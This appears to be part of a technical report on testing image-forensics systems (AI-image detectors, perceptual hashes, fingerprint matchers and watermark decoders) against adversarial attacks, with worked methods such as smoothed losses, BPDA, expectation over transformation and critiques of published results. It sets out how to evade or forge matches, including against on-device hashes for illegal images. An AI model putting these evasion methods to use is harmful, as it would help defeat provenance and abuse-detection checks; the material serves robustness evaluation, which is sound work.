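Most detectors end with a hard step, such as comparing a score with a threshold, rounding a value to a bit or picking the nearest database entry. The output jumps between values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Testers replace the jump with a smooth curve while they search for an attack, then score the finished image with the original hard rule. A common replacement is σ(βu), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and the constant β sets how steep the rise is.

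| Output | Deployed decision | Objective for evasion | Objective for a false alarm or forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score s | Flag if s > τ | Minimise s − τ | Maximise s − τ on an innocent picture |
| Watermark bits: decoder values dᵢ, embedded bits mᵢ = ±1 | Accept if at least k signs match | Minimise Σ σ(β mᵢdᵢ) | Maximise the same sum on an unmarked picture |
| Embedding φ | Return the nearest entry, if it lies within distance τ | Move φ away from the original until another entry is nearer or the distance exceeds τ | Move φ towards a chosen entry until it is the nearest and within τ |
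| Mask with score sⱼ for pixel j | Mark the pixel if sⱼ > τ | Minimise Σ σ(β(sⱼ − τ)) over edited pixels | Maximise the same sum over untouched pixels |

The smooth count in the watermark row matters because an attacker can lower the plain sum without flipping any bits. Suppose four bits all match, with values mᵢdᵢ of 5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the first value to 1 reduces the plain sum by 4 but flips nothing, while lowering the other three to −0.1 reduces it by only 0.6 but flips all three. With β = 10, the smooth count barely changes in the first case and falls by about 1.4 in the second. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss like the plain sum inconsistent, meaning that even a perfect search for its best value may not produce a successful attack. A very steep curve is nearly flat at a confident bit and gives the attack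 little gradient there, so testers should try several values of β.

If the circulating copy is identical to the original, the distance between their embeddings is zero, and so is the gradient of the squared distance. The attack therefore has to start from a small random change to the copy.

If a detector outputs a mask and the edit covers 5% of the picture, the untouched area has 19 times as much weight as the edit in an attack loss averaged over all pixels. The attack may then fill the map with false alarms and leave the real edit marked. F1 falls sharply, but an investigator can still see the edit in the map, so the tester should measure hiding and false marking separately. Some tools also classify the whole image by its highest pixel score. The gradient of a maximum comes from only one pixel, and (1/β) log Σ exp(βsⱼ), where sⱼ is the score of pixel j, is a smoother substitute that draws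 on all the high-scoring pixels.

### The deployed threshold

Many binary classifiers switch their answer at a probability of 0.5, and attack code often assumes this threshold. Detector operators usually choose a threshold that gives an acceptable FPR, and that threshold can be far from 0.5.

Suppose the linear detector from the previous section, whose absolute weights add up to 100, converts its score s into a probability σ(s), and a generated image scores 2, a probability of 0.88. To reach 0.5, the attacker must lower the score by 2, which takes a budget of 5.1/255. If the operator flags everything above 0.1, the score has to fall by 4.2, which takes 10.7/255. At a budget of 8/255, a tester who uses a threshold of 0.5 would report a miss on an image that the deployed detector still flags.

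Using the wrong threshold can also make an attack look weaker than it is. With a budget of 12/255, the attacker could push the probability below the 0.1 threshold, but attack code that stops once the probability drops below 0.5 would stop too early and record a failure. Testers should set the threshold on clean images at the stated FPR, freeze it, and then use it in the loss, the stopping rule and the final score.

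They should also attack both real and generated images at that threshold. A detector that flags every picture has a TPR of 100% under any attack. On a test set with equal numbers of real and generated images, an accuracy of 60% under attack could mean a TPR of 60% with an FPR of 40%, or a TPR of 100% with an FPR of 80%. The second detector is useless to a newsroom because an attacker can make most genuine photographs look fake.

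### When the detector must catch every attack

Some systems pair a classifier with a separate detector meant to spot attacked inputs, so an attacker has to get past both. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested such detectors with several attacks on each image. They kept only the attacks that fooled the classifier, then counted the image as a true positive if the detector caught all of them and a false negative if it missed any. They counted false positives only on clean images.

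The joint score could be much worse than the score against any single attack. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on the density of a network's internal features had an AUC between 69.8% and 74.3%, averaged over budgets, against ℓ1 attacks that each used one of four losses. Against all four together, its AUC was 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Successful attacks with different losses leave images in different places. Cross-entropy tends to push an image deep into the wrong class, while the Gini impurity loss leaves it near the boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

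Joint scores are not always lower, though. The feature squeezing detector scored 73.5% against the Gini attacks alone and 75.4% against all four. Granese and colleagues explain that the sets of images differ, because an image enters a single attack's tally only if that attack fooled the classifier. Using the same images in every tally and counting a failed attack as a failure for the attacker avoids this.

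Standard AutoAttack can't run this test, because it drops an image after the first attack that fools the classifier. If the detector catches that attack, one of the untried attacks might still have got through. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, therefore modified it to pair several attacks with several losses and require the detector to catch every success. They also ran attacks on the classifier and the detectors together. Their own defence, which combines four small detectors, had these AUCs on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞:

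| Budget | PGD and two simpler attacks, classifier only | Modified AutoAttack | Attacks on classifier and detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 (about 8/255) | 82.3% | 75.7% | 40.2% |
| 0.0625 | 92.0% | 76.0% | 37.9% |
| 0.25 | 95.9% | 76.8% | 36.5% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 76.1% | 36.7% |

An AUC below 50% means that the defence tended to rate attacked images as more natural than clean ones. The results in the last column come from attacks that gave the detectors a weight of 0.1 in the gradient. With a weight of 10, the AUC at a budget of 0.25 was 65.4%. Testers need to vary this weight too, because trying only 10 would have made the defence look much better.

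Granese and colleagues argue that attacking with many standard methods is more realistic than an adaptive attack, which requires detailed knowledge of the defence. That may be true of some attackers, but their figures show how much the results depend on that assumption. A company can't assume attackers lack this knowledge if its detector runs on users' devices. A test against an attacker who ignores the detector gives only an upper bound on its detection rate.

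AutoAttack's rule of stopping at the first success is correct for a single tamper or watermark detector, as long as success means the detector gave the wrong answer. The joint test matters when a platform requires a picture to pass more than one check, such as a watermark decoder and a filter for suspicious noise.

### Attacks that survive in a file

An attacker searches over images with fractional pixel values, and rounding those values to whole steps when saving can erase the attack or enlarge it. For example, if an ℓ2 budget of 0.7 is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, every value moves by 0.46 of a step, and rounding removes the entire change. With a budget of 1, every value moves by 0.66 of a step, which rounds to a full step, and the saved change has an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, well over the budget. A realisable attack is one that the tester scores, and checks against the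 budget, after saving the image in the format that would circulate.

JPEG compression distorts a picture more than rounding does. It splits the picture into small blocks, converts each into frequencies and stores them coarsely, which degrades fine noise most. It can also move pixel values by more than eight steps near sharp edges, even in an unattacked picture, so testers need to state whether the budget applies before compression or to the difference between the attacked JPEG and a JPEG of the original. The quality setting also matters, because an attack may survive light compression but fail under stronger compression.

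Rounding has no useful gradient. To get around this, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker runs the real compression when computing the detector's output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This works because a compressed picture is close to the original. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When they also skipped the real compression when computing the output, the attack either failed or was many times less effective on the defences they tried.

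An attack must also account for resizing. Detectors often shrink an upload before processing it, and the attacker controls only the upload. If the detector averages a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels down to 224 by 224, each small pixel is the mean of about 239 large ones, so shifting it by one step means shifting all 239 by one step. The ℓ∞ budget stays the same, but the ℓ2 norm is about 15 times larger than at the small size. Results for the same ℓ2 budget at different resolutions therefore describe attackers of different strength. Averaging is linear, so the tester can include it in the attack and compute exact gradients through it.

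The same applies to any other stage of the system. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the fingerprint model OSCAR-Net, they treated the output of its object detector as fixed, and they suspect this weakened their ℓ2 attacks.

### Averaging over random transformations

An attacker often doesn't know which crop or compression a platform will apply, and some detectors add random noise on purpose. An attack computed for one random draw may fail on the next. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). For random transformations t and a detector score s, the attacker uses

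∇ E[ s(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ s(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ s(tᵢ(x)),

the average gradient over n draws. The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of n, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

Randomness also complicates scoring. Tramèr and colleagues examined a randomised classifier that gave the wrong answer on an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 tries give a better than even chance of at least one success. A report on a randomised detector should specify whether the attacker gets one attempt or many.

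### Masked gradients

Gradient masking can also make an attack fail. Athalye and colleagues call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defence's design, and they distinguish three causes.

- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, or from numerical instability. The attacker uses BPDA.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the detector or its preprocessing. The attacker uses EOT.
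- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans the image with a second network. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the search runs over images which the cleaning step leaves unchanged.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed, without formal proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the attack budget each paper had set.

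The k-winners-take-all network in the previous section has deliberately unusable gradients. Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss and found flat plateaus separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any one point was informative only within a tiny neighbourhood. They instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, at a budget of 8/255. This reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so the defence had made the model less robust.

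### Why good tests still failed

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had one, and used known techniques to reduce the robustness of every defence below what its paper had claimed. They blame the evaluation method, because papers tended to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what the new one required. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the original ones, with a single loss that covered either the whole defence or only its weakest component.

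The adversarial-example detector by Roth and colleagues is the closest of the thirteen to the detectors in this report. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's logits shift, since attacked images are expected to be less stable. It thresholds the sum of two terms. One is large when noise often changes the predicted class, and the other is large when the classifier is unusually confident. PGD drives images to extreme confidence, which raises the confidence term. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop near the decision boundary, which raises the noise term. Roth and colleagues claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They had tested it against PGD with EOT, which makes an image more stable under noise but still leaves the confidence abnormal.

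Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for an attacked image x′ that minimised ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖², where z is the list of logits. The result resembled an ordinary image in both respects. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. With EOT added to the new objective, it caught none, though it still flagged some clean images by mistake. The Fourier filter that Lorenz and colleagues trained on AutoAttack images rests on a similar assumption, that future attacks will share the peculiarities of those in the training set.

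Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is compatible with using AutoAttack, because Croce and Hein propose their ensemble only as a minimum test. Running even this minimum test on a detector first requires the changes to the loss, threshold and file format described above.

### A checklist

Athalye and colleagues list signs of a masked gradient that a reader can often check from a paper's own tables. Rewritten for detectors, and with a test of convergence added, they are:

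1. Success must not fall as the budget grows. An image that evades the detector at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The first column of AUCs in the table above breaks this rule, since the defence seems to improve from 82.3% to 95.9% as the attacker gains freedom. Those attacks used their larger budget without regard to the detectors and became easier to spot. Testers can correct such a curve by carrying successful images forward to every larger budget.
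2. An unlimited budget must succeed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey. If the detector doesn't flag plain grey, every flagged picture can evade it at that budget, and an attack that fails there is broken.
3. White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box ones, because the attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. If Square Attack, a transfer attack or 100,000 random changes within the budget beat the gradient attack, the gradient is probably masked.
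4. Attacks with many steps must do at least as well as attacks with one. Otherwise the search is probably getting stuck.
5. More steps and more random starts must not change the result. The k-winners-take-all paper had used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. A flat curve is only weak reassurance, because a badly chosen step size also produces one, so the tester should vary the step size as well.

Plain adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues proposed it, passed the five checks on the original list, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it. Failing any of these checks shows that an attack needs work, but an attack can pass them all and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the evaluation of the noise-based detector, but then reduced its detection rate to zero.

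## Do image fingerprints still find the original when the image is attacked?

A fingerprint model without adversarial training misses nearly every original under a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training recovers most of those matches at that budget, but recall drops steeply at larger ones. The most complete measurements come from ARIA (Andriushchenko et al., 2022).

### Two matchers with opposite goals

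ARIA covers the fingerprint model by Black and colleagues and OSCAR-Net. Black's model should match an edited photograph to its original, so an attacker tries to prevent the match. OSCAR-Net should not match the two, so an attacker tries to cause a match.

Both models learn by comparison. The training program makes two versions of each picture in a batch, then adjusts the model so that the two versions get similar fingerprints and different pictures get dissimilar ones. If φᵢ is the fingerprint of version i and φⱼ that of its partner, the loss for version i is

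ℓᵢ = −log [ e^(cos(φᵢ, φⱼ)/T) / Σ over k ≠ i of e^(cos(φᵢ, φₖ)/T) ].

The cosine is 1 when two fingerprints point in the same direction, and the constant T sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences. An edited photograph and its original can be partners for Black's model, but only benign copies can be partners for OSCAR-Net.

Suppose T is 0.1, the partner has a cosine of 0.9, and the only two other versions in the batch each have 0.4. The loss is about 0.01. If an attack lowers the partner's cosine to 0.5 and raises one of the others to 0.6, the loss rises to about 1.4. The loss depends on both how far the image is from the right picture and how close it is to a wrong one.

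ARIA's robust contrastive learning is adversarial training with a contrastive loss. For Black's approach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained on a million images from Behance, an online portfolio site. Some of their models learn to output a binary code, which takes less memory and makes searching faster. OSCAR-Net's training attack moves the fingerprint of an edited copy closer to that of its original.

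### Recall on edited photographs

The main test of Black's approach was the PSBattles search among two million stock images, with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. The step size started at 4/255 and halved three times. The researchers attacked the picture before resizing, computed gradients through the resizing, and saved the results at JPEG quality 90. The table gives top-1 recall in per cent.

| Model | Edited, no attack | Edited, attacked | Edited and distorted, no attack | Edited and distorted, attacked |
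|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | 80.1 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 0.0 |
| Undefended, trained on Behance | 88.6 | 0.4 | 84.7 | 1.0 |
| ARIA, trained at 2/255 | 90.8 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 63.0 |
| ARIA, trained at 4/255 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 69.7 |
| ARIA, trained at 8/255 | 90.4 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 69.3 |

Black's model scored 80.1% without an attack and 0.0% under attack, while ARIA scored 91.6% and 85.1%. Under attack, Black's model did not have the right original even among its first 100 results. Without an attack, the change of training set and recipe accounts for 8.5 points of ARIA's 11.5-point gain, since the undefended Behance model already reached 88.6%, and adversarial training accounts for the other 3. Under attack, almost all of the gain comes from adversarial training, since the same recipe without it scored 0.4%.

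The last column is closer to what a newsroom would face, because a doctored picture has usually also been resized or compressed by the time it arrives. There the best model failed to find the original for three pictures in ten. Some of those misses come from the database index, which speeds up the search by storing fingerprints approximately. With an exact search, the model trained at 4/255 found 83.3% of the originals instead of 69.7%, but exact search is too slow to be practical for a database this size.

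Andriushchenko and colleagues tested larger budgets on an easier task, matching benignly distorted Behance images to their originals among only 500 distractors. The model trained at 4/255 had a recall of 98.4% without an attack, 50.6% at 16/255 and 9.8% at 32/255. Training at 8/255 raised the last two figures to 60.0% and 15.4%. Both models therefore resisted attacks somewhat beyond their training budgets, but missed most originals at 32/255. Recall at these budgets would probably be lower with a database of two million images, which contains 4,000 times as many wrong answers.

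The paper gives its ℓ2 budget as 0.5 in the text but 5.0 in the results table, and 5.0 is almost certainly right. The attack's step size was 0.5, which probably slipped into the text, and a parallel test on OSCAR-Net used a budget of 5. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, a budget of 0.5 would change each pixel value by a third of an intensity level, which rounding would erase, while a budget of 5 changes each value by 3.3 levels. At a budget of 5, the undefended model fell to 0.0% and the model trained at 4/255 kept 84.0%. Using the 0.5 figure would make the undefended model look ten times more fragile than the test showed.

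The attack passes two of the checks in the previous section. Recall falls as the perturbation budget grows, and the attack succeeds when the budget is unlimited. In each case the researchers tried, 1,000 steps of PGD starting from a plain grey image produced an image with exactly the target's binary hash.

A stronger attack may exist, because the objective only pushes the copy's fingerprint away from the original's. If the attacked fingerprint ends up 1.2 from the original's and 1.3 from the nearest other entry, the search still returns the original. Moving it towards a particular wrong image might have changed the result at a smaller distance from the original. The 85.1% is therefore an upper bound on worst-case recall at 8/255.

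### When the match should fail

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked OSCAR-Net by altering edited copies so that they would match their originals, in a test with 100,000 distractors and an attack budget of 8/255. Inverse recall, which is high when the model does not match edited copies to their originals, fell from 81.05% to 22.87% on the undefended model. The defended version, trained at 8/255, scored 85.88% without an attack and 66.28% with one.

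The defence lowered top-1 recall for benign copies from 66.35% to 38.11%, so the defended model fails to rank the original first for about six in ten pictures that have only been resized or compressed. Training with a smaller perturbation budget hardly helps. Models trained at 2/255 and 4/255 scored 39.63% and 43.38% on benign copies but resisted attacks much less well, with inverse recall of 42.84% and 45.17%. The researchers attribute the loss to a trade-off, already present in the original OSCAR-Net, between tolerating harmless changes and noticing edits. Training the model to keep edited copies apart from their originals under attack makes it better at noticing edits but less tolerant of harmless changes.

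The F score combines the two recalls, but the published values are half the usual harmonic mean. This doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, but it can mislead anyone comparing the values with another paper's F1. On the usual scale, the undefended model scores 73.0 without an attack and 34.0 with one, while the model trained at 8/255 scores 52.8 and 48.4, so an archive that is rarely attacked would do better with the undefended model.

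The evaluation did not measure attacks on benign copies, which an attacker would use to make an authentic photograph lose its provenance. The forgery attack may also be weak. For the model trained at 8/255, doubling the attack budget from 16/255 to 32/255 lowered inverse recall only from 49.56% to 47.09%. Holding the object detector's output fixed may have weakened this attack too.

### The comparator

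The comparator assigns each matched pair to one of three classes and draws a heatmap on a 7 by 7 grid. An attack on the query alone, at 8/255, cut the undefended comparator's average precision (how well it ranks pairs within each class) from 96.4% to 0.6%. The overlap between its heatmap and the true edited area (shared area divided by combined area) fell from 58.1% to 5.1%.

Adversarial training at 8/255 brought average precision under attack to 90.7% and the overlap to 44.9%, but lowered them by 0.9 and 2.2 points on unattacked pictures. With a small training budget, results differed widely between classes. The comparator trained at 2/255 had an average precision of 65.0% under attack, but only 21.6% on pictures with nothing except benign changes, so an attacker could still have made many honest copies look doctored. Training at 8/255 raised that class to 86.6%. It also largely stopped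 attacks that steer the heatmap. When the attacker chose one cell of the grid as the false edit, the heatmap's overlap with that cell was 48.3% for the undefended comparator and 3.9% for the defended one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues evaluated the fingerprint model and the comparator separately. A user gets the right answer only if both work, so an attacker has to defeat only one. The whole system must therefore handle a smaller share of pictures correctly than either part's score suggests.

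### DinoHash and an unexplained percentage

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry in which AI companies store hashes of the pictures they generate. Its hash, DinoHash, starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that turns a picture into 768 numbers. A linear step reduces these to 96 uncorrelated numbers, and the sign of each becomes one bit of the hash.

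Their first attempt at adversarial training asked the model to give an attacked picture the same hash as the clean one. The model learned to give every picture the same hash, which satisfies that request perfectly and is useless. They then kept a frozen copy of the original model, H₀, and used the objective

minimise over H the sum over images of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖H(x′) − H₀(x)‖₁ ],

where the norm on the right counts the bits that differ. The new model now has to reproduce the old model's hash, so it can't collapse. In practice they replaced the bit count with a cross-entropy loss on the 96 numbers before rounding, and added a heavily weighted term for clean pictures. The inner attack was APGD with 10 steps at 8/255, and training ran for 20,000 batches of 256 pictures. Singhi and colleagues believed that they were the first to train a perceptual hash this way, but ARIA had included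 adversarially trained binary hashes three years earlier.

Singhi and colleagues then ran APGD for 100 steps against three systems. DinoHash scored 62.0% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.8% at 8/255. NeuralHash, Apple's hash for finding known illegal images, scored 0.1% and 0.0%, and Stable Signature, a watermark from Meta, scored 0.0% at both budgets. The researchers label these figures only as "performance". The figures can't be the attack's success rates, because the researchers write that the attack was almost perfect against NeuralHash and Stable Signature.

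The percentage may be bit accuracy, the average share of bits that the attack leaves unchanged, which the researchers use for hashes elsewhere. If so, an attacked picture keeps about 60 of its 96 bits on average at 4/255, while two unrelated hashes would agree on about 48 by chance. If bits behave like coin flips, a threshold loose enough to accept 60 matching bits would also accept about 0.9% of unrelated pairs, or roughly 9,000 false matches per query in a registry of a million pictures. The example threshold in the researchers' own search system allows 8 differing bits, and the typical attacked picture would differ in about 36.

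The percentage may instead be the share of attacked pictures that still match, in which case 38% escape at 4/255 under a threshold that Singhi and colleagues don't state. The zeros for the other two systems fit both interpretations, since a strong white-box attack could flip every bit or stop every picture from matching. The published figures don't settle the question, but the evaluation code that Proteus Photos lists among its public files might. Its page of released models, *DINOHash*, offers a 512-bit version as the flagship.

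Under either interpretation, the rise from 62.0% to 64.8% fails the first check in the previous section's list, and the true figure at 8/255 is at most 62.0%. The rise is small enough to be due to chance if the test set was small. Alternatively, if the test used the same cross-entropy loss as the training, the attack could have used its larger budget to push already flipped bits further instead of flipping new ones.

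This problem is more serious for the companion detector, which checks whether images missing from the registry are AI-generated. Singhi and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps of APGD on balanced sets from four generators, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Average accuracy | No attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.711 | 0.647 | 0.663 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 0.644 | 0.845 | 0.837 |

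A white-box attacker can always leave the picture unchanged, so a correctly scored attack can't raise accuracy above the clean figure. The trained detector's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most its clean accuracy of 0.644, and the 0.845 measured under attack can't be a valid measure of its robustness. The attack also barely hurt the ordinary detector, although undefended networks usually collapse at these budgets, possibly because the clean pictures went through the random cropping and compression of the main tests and the attacked ones did not. An error in the attack's direction would have a similar effect.

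DinoHash's true positive rates come from a different experiment, with no attack. Each picture went through a simulated screenshot (a 20% crop from every side and JPEG compression at quality 30), then a brightness change, contrast change, blur or median filter, and finally had a square erased and a line of random text added. Singhi and colleagues measured the true positive rate on up to a million pictures, but calculated the false positive rate because they considered it too small to measure. Their formula treats each of the 96 hash bits as a coin flip and gives the chance that more than τ of them match. The detector also accepts exactly τ matches, so at a threshold of 88 bits the formula's result is about eleven times too low, though the corrected rate is still only about 2 in 10¹⁸ per comparison. Whether the bits of real hashes behave like coin flips matters far more than this error.

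If a match allows up to 8 differing bits, an attacker can break it by flipping nine, not the half or more that Singhi and colleagues cite when they argue that hashes are harder to attack than classifiers. Their claim that encrypting the registry makes forged matches impossible is also wrong. Encryption hides other people's hashes, but an attacker who has a copy of a registered picture, perhaps one that they generated themselves, can compute its hash with the public model and alter another picture to bring its hash closer.

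### Hashes already in service

Companies keep the inner workings of some widely used hashes secret, so many tests of them are black-box. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and an updated version of NeuralHash on 100 ImageNet photographs. The attacker could query the hash about 5,000 times per picture, and the normalised ℓ2 change per pixel could not exceed 0.1. If that is a root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows a typical change of about 25/255 per value, three times the usual limit of 8/255.

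An attack counted as a success if it stayed within those limits and changed at least a stated share of the hash bits. The table gives the highest success rate among six attacks.

| Share of bits that must change | PhotoDNA (1,152 bits) | PDQ (256 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues conclude that the three hashes are notably robust, mainly because of the results in the 30% row. They chose 30% because most pairs of different pictures differ by more than that. But an evader only has to push the image past the operator's matching threshold. If the operator accepts differences of up to 10%, the top row applies, and NeuralHash fails almost every time. PDQ held up best at every threshold.

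The limit on queries matters as much. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier study that evaded PDQ on 73% of pictures at the same limit on distortion, using up to eight million queries per picture. An online service can cap queries, but a hash can't if it runs on the user's own device, which is how Apple had planned to run NeuralHash. Imperial College London's *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust* (2022) argues, contrary to Madden and colleagues, that a black-box attacker can evade such on-device scanning with a picture that still resembles the original.

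Forging a match was much harder. With up to 5,000 queries, no attack brought an image's hash within 10%, 20% or 30% of a chosen target on any of the three systems. Madden and colleagues cite another group that reached an 83% success rate on PhotoDNA at the 30% threshold, but with two million queries and about twice the permitted distortion.

Another defense flipped a random tenth of the bits before each comparison to spoil the attacker's estimates. At the 30% level, this reduced the best success rate on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, but at the 10% level the attacks still succeeded on every picture.

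Some ordinary edits defeated these fingerprints more often than some of the attacks did. At the 30% level, a vignette filter, which darkens the corners, defeated PhotoDNA on 94% of 1,000 pictures, NeuralHash on 57% and PDQ on 44%. Rotation by a random angle defeated all three on at least 96%. JPEG compression and resizing defeated none of them at that level.

Madden and colleagues report that, in these tests, many unrelated pictures got NeuralHash codes that differ in as few as 30% of their bits. If NeuralHash's 96 bits were independent coin flips, only about 3 pairs in 100,000 would be that close. Dependence between bits could also affect DinoHash's calculated FPR. DinoHash removes correlations between its bits, which should help, but uncorrelated bits can still depend on one another. Only a count on real pictures would show how often unrelated ones match.

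### Noise, certificates and collisions

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent comparison. It tests eight hashes against attacks with full white-box access, using 300 pictures for each hash and counting a match when at most 20% of the bits differ. The attack was PGD with 300 steps and three random starts, at ℓ2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180 on 512 by 512 pixel colour pictures. The six hashes without certified training, including NeuralHash and DINOHash, failed on every picture. The workshop paper *DINOHash* (2025) had described that hash as adversarially trained.

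That result doesn't refute DinoHash's figures at 8/255, because it comes from attacks with larger budgets. At this resolution, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 28, while an ℓ2 budget of 40 spread evenly changes every value by 11.5/255. Sun and colleagues also find that image quality falls sharply as the budget grows.

Their defence, DualShield, does not change the hash model. Before the owner publishes a picture, a program changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 so that the picture's hash lies further from the matching threshold. When somebody submits a copy, the system adds random noise to both pictures, compares them thousands of times and takes the majority answer. The table gives rates in per cent for six of the eight hashes, with the attack figures averaged over the three budgets.

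| Hash | Evaded, undefended | Evaded, defended | Benign copies missed, defended | Unrelated pairs matched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100.0 | 20.6 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOHash | 100.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| SSCD | 100.0 | 3.3 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| SimDINO | 100.0 | 43.7 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| C-PDNA | 94.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| C-PDQ | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The defence cut the average evasion rate across all eight hashes from 98.6% to 11.8%. The defended rate was 0.09% at a budget of 40 and 30.8% at 180. These rates may be too low because, as Sun and colleagues describe the attack, it searched against the hash itself, and they applied the noisy comparisons only to the finished picture. An attacker who averaged gradients over the noise, as in expectation over transformation, might evade detection more often.

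The defence raised the share of benign copies that SSCD, a copy-detection model, missed from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. Hardening can also visibly alter the picture. On SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, hardened pictures scored 0.700 for DINOHash and 0.987 for C-PDQ. The defence works only for pictures whose owner runs the program before first releasing them, which excludes existing archives and the illegal images already in circulation.

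DualShield also certifies robustness to changes in the query image with an ℓ2 norm below about 0.3. Spread evenly over the image, such a change is less than a tenth of one intensity step per pixel value. The smallest budget in the attack test is more than 130 times larger. Seven of the eight hashes have the same average certified radius, 0.2993, because that is the most that 5,000 noisy comparisons can certify at the chosen noise level and confidence. The radius therefore can't be used to rank the hashes.

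*CertPHash*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, builds certification into the training of the hash itself, producing C-PDNA and C-PDQ. Both kept their 0% evasion rate with DualShield at every budget, but C-PDQ also matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures that Sun and colleagues tried, with or without DualShield. A hash that matches every picture can't be evaded, but it can't help an investigator find the original. The common 20% threshold may be wrong for C-PDQ, or its training may have left many bits the same for every picture. C-PDNA's false match rate was 5.7%, which would still produce 57,000 false matches for one query against a million unrelated entries.

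Adversarial training has also been used outside hashing. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, on attacked images without using labels. They report that its features then measure the similarity of two images better than existing metrics and also resist attacks. Fingerprint search also depends on measuring image similarity, so such a model could be a starting point for a new hash, but its recall in a large database would need a separate test.

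## How do watermark detection rates change with what the attacker knows?

Unlike fingerprinting software, watermarking software adds a faint pattern to the picture, which an attacker can target. An attacker with full access to a learned decoder can cancel the pattern with a change about as small as the rounding error in an ordinary image file. An attacker with no access has to alter the picture roughly thirty times as much. Published detection rates depend heavily on how much access the testers gave the attacker and whether the attack made proper use of it.

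### From decoder outputs to a decision

Most recent watermarks use two neural networks trained together. An embedder changes the image slightly to encode a string of bits, and a decoder outputs one number per bit, whose sign gives the bit's value. Training includes compressing, blurring or cropping the images before they reach the decoder, so the networks learn to make watermarks that survive these changes.

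A platform that only wants to know whether the mark is present can work with the raw numbers. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, collect the decoder's M outputs in a vector r and write the embedded bits as a vector k with entries of ±1/√M. The detector computes

c = |r·k| / ‖r‖,

the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and flags the picture if c is large enough. Suppose the message is 1110, so k = (½, ½, ½, −½), and the decoder returns r = (2, 1, −0.5, −1). Three of the four signs are right, r·k is 1.75, ‖r‖ is 2.5, and c is 0.7. The wrong bit costs little because its output is small.

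If r is equally likely to point in any direction on an unmarked picture, the chance of reaching c by accident is

FPR = 1 − I(c²; ½, (M−1)/2),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistical software provides. Four bits prove almost nothing, since 19% of unmarked pictures would reach 0.7. With 256 bits, a cosine of 0.30 already corresponds to one false alarm in a million. If all the outputs are equally large, that means 167 matching bits, the same threshold that the coin-flip calculation gave for Pixel Seal.

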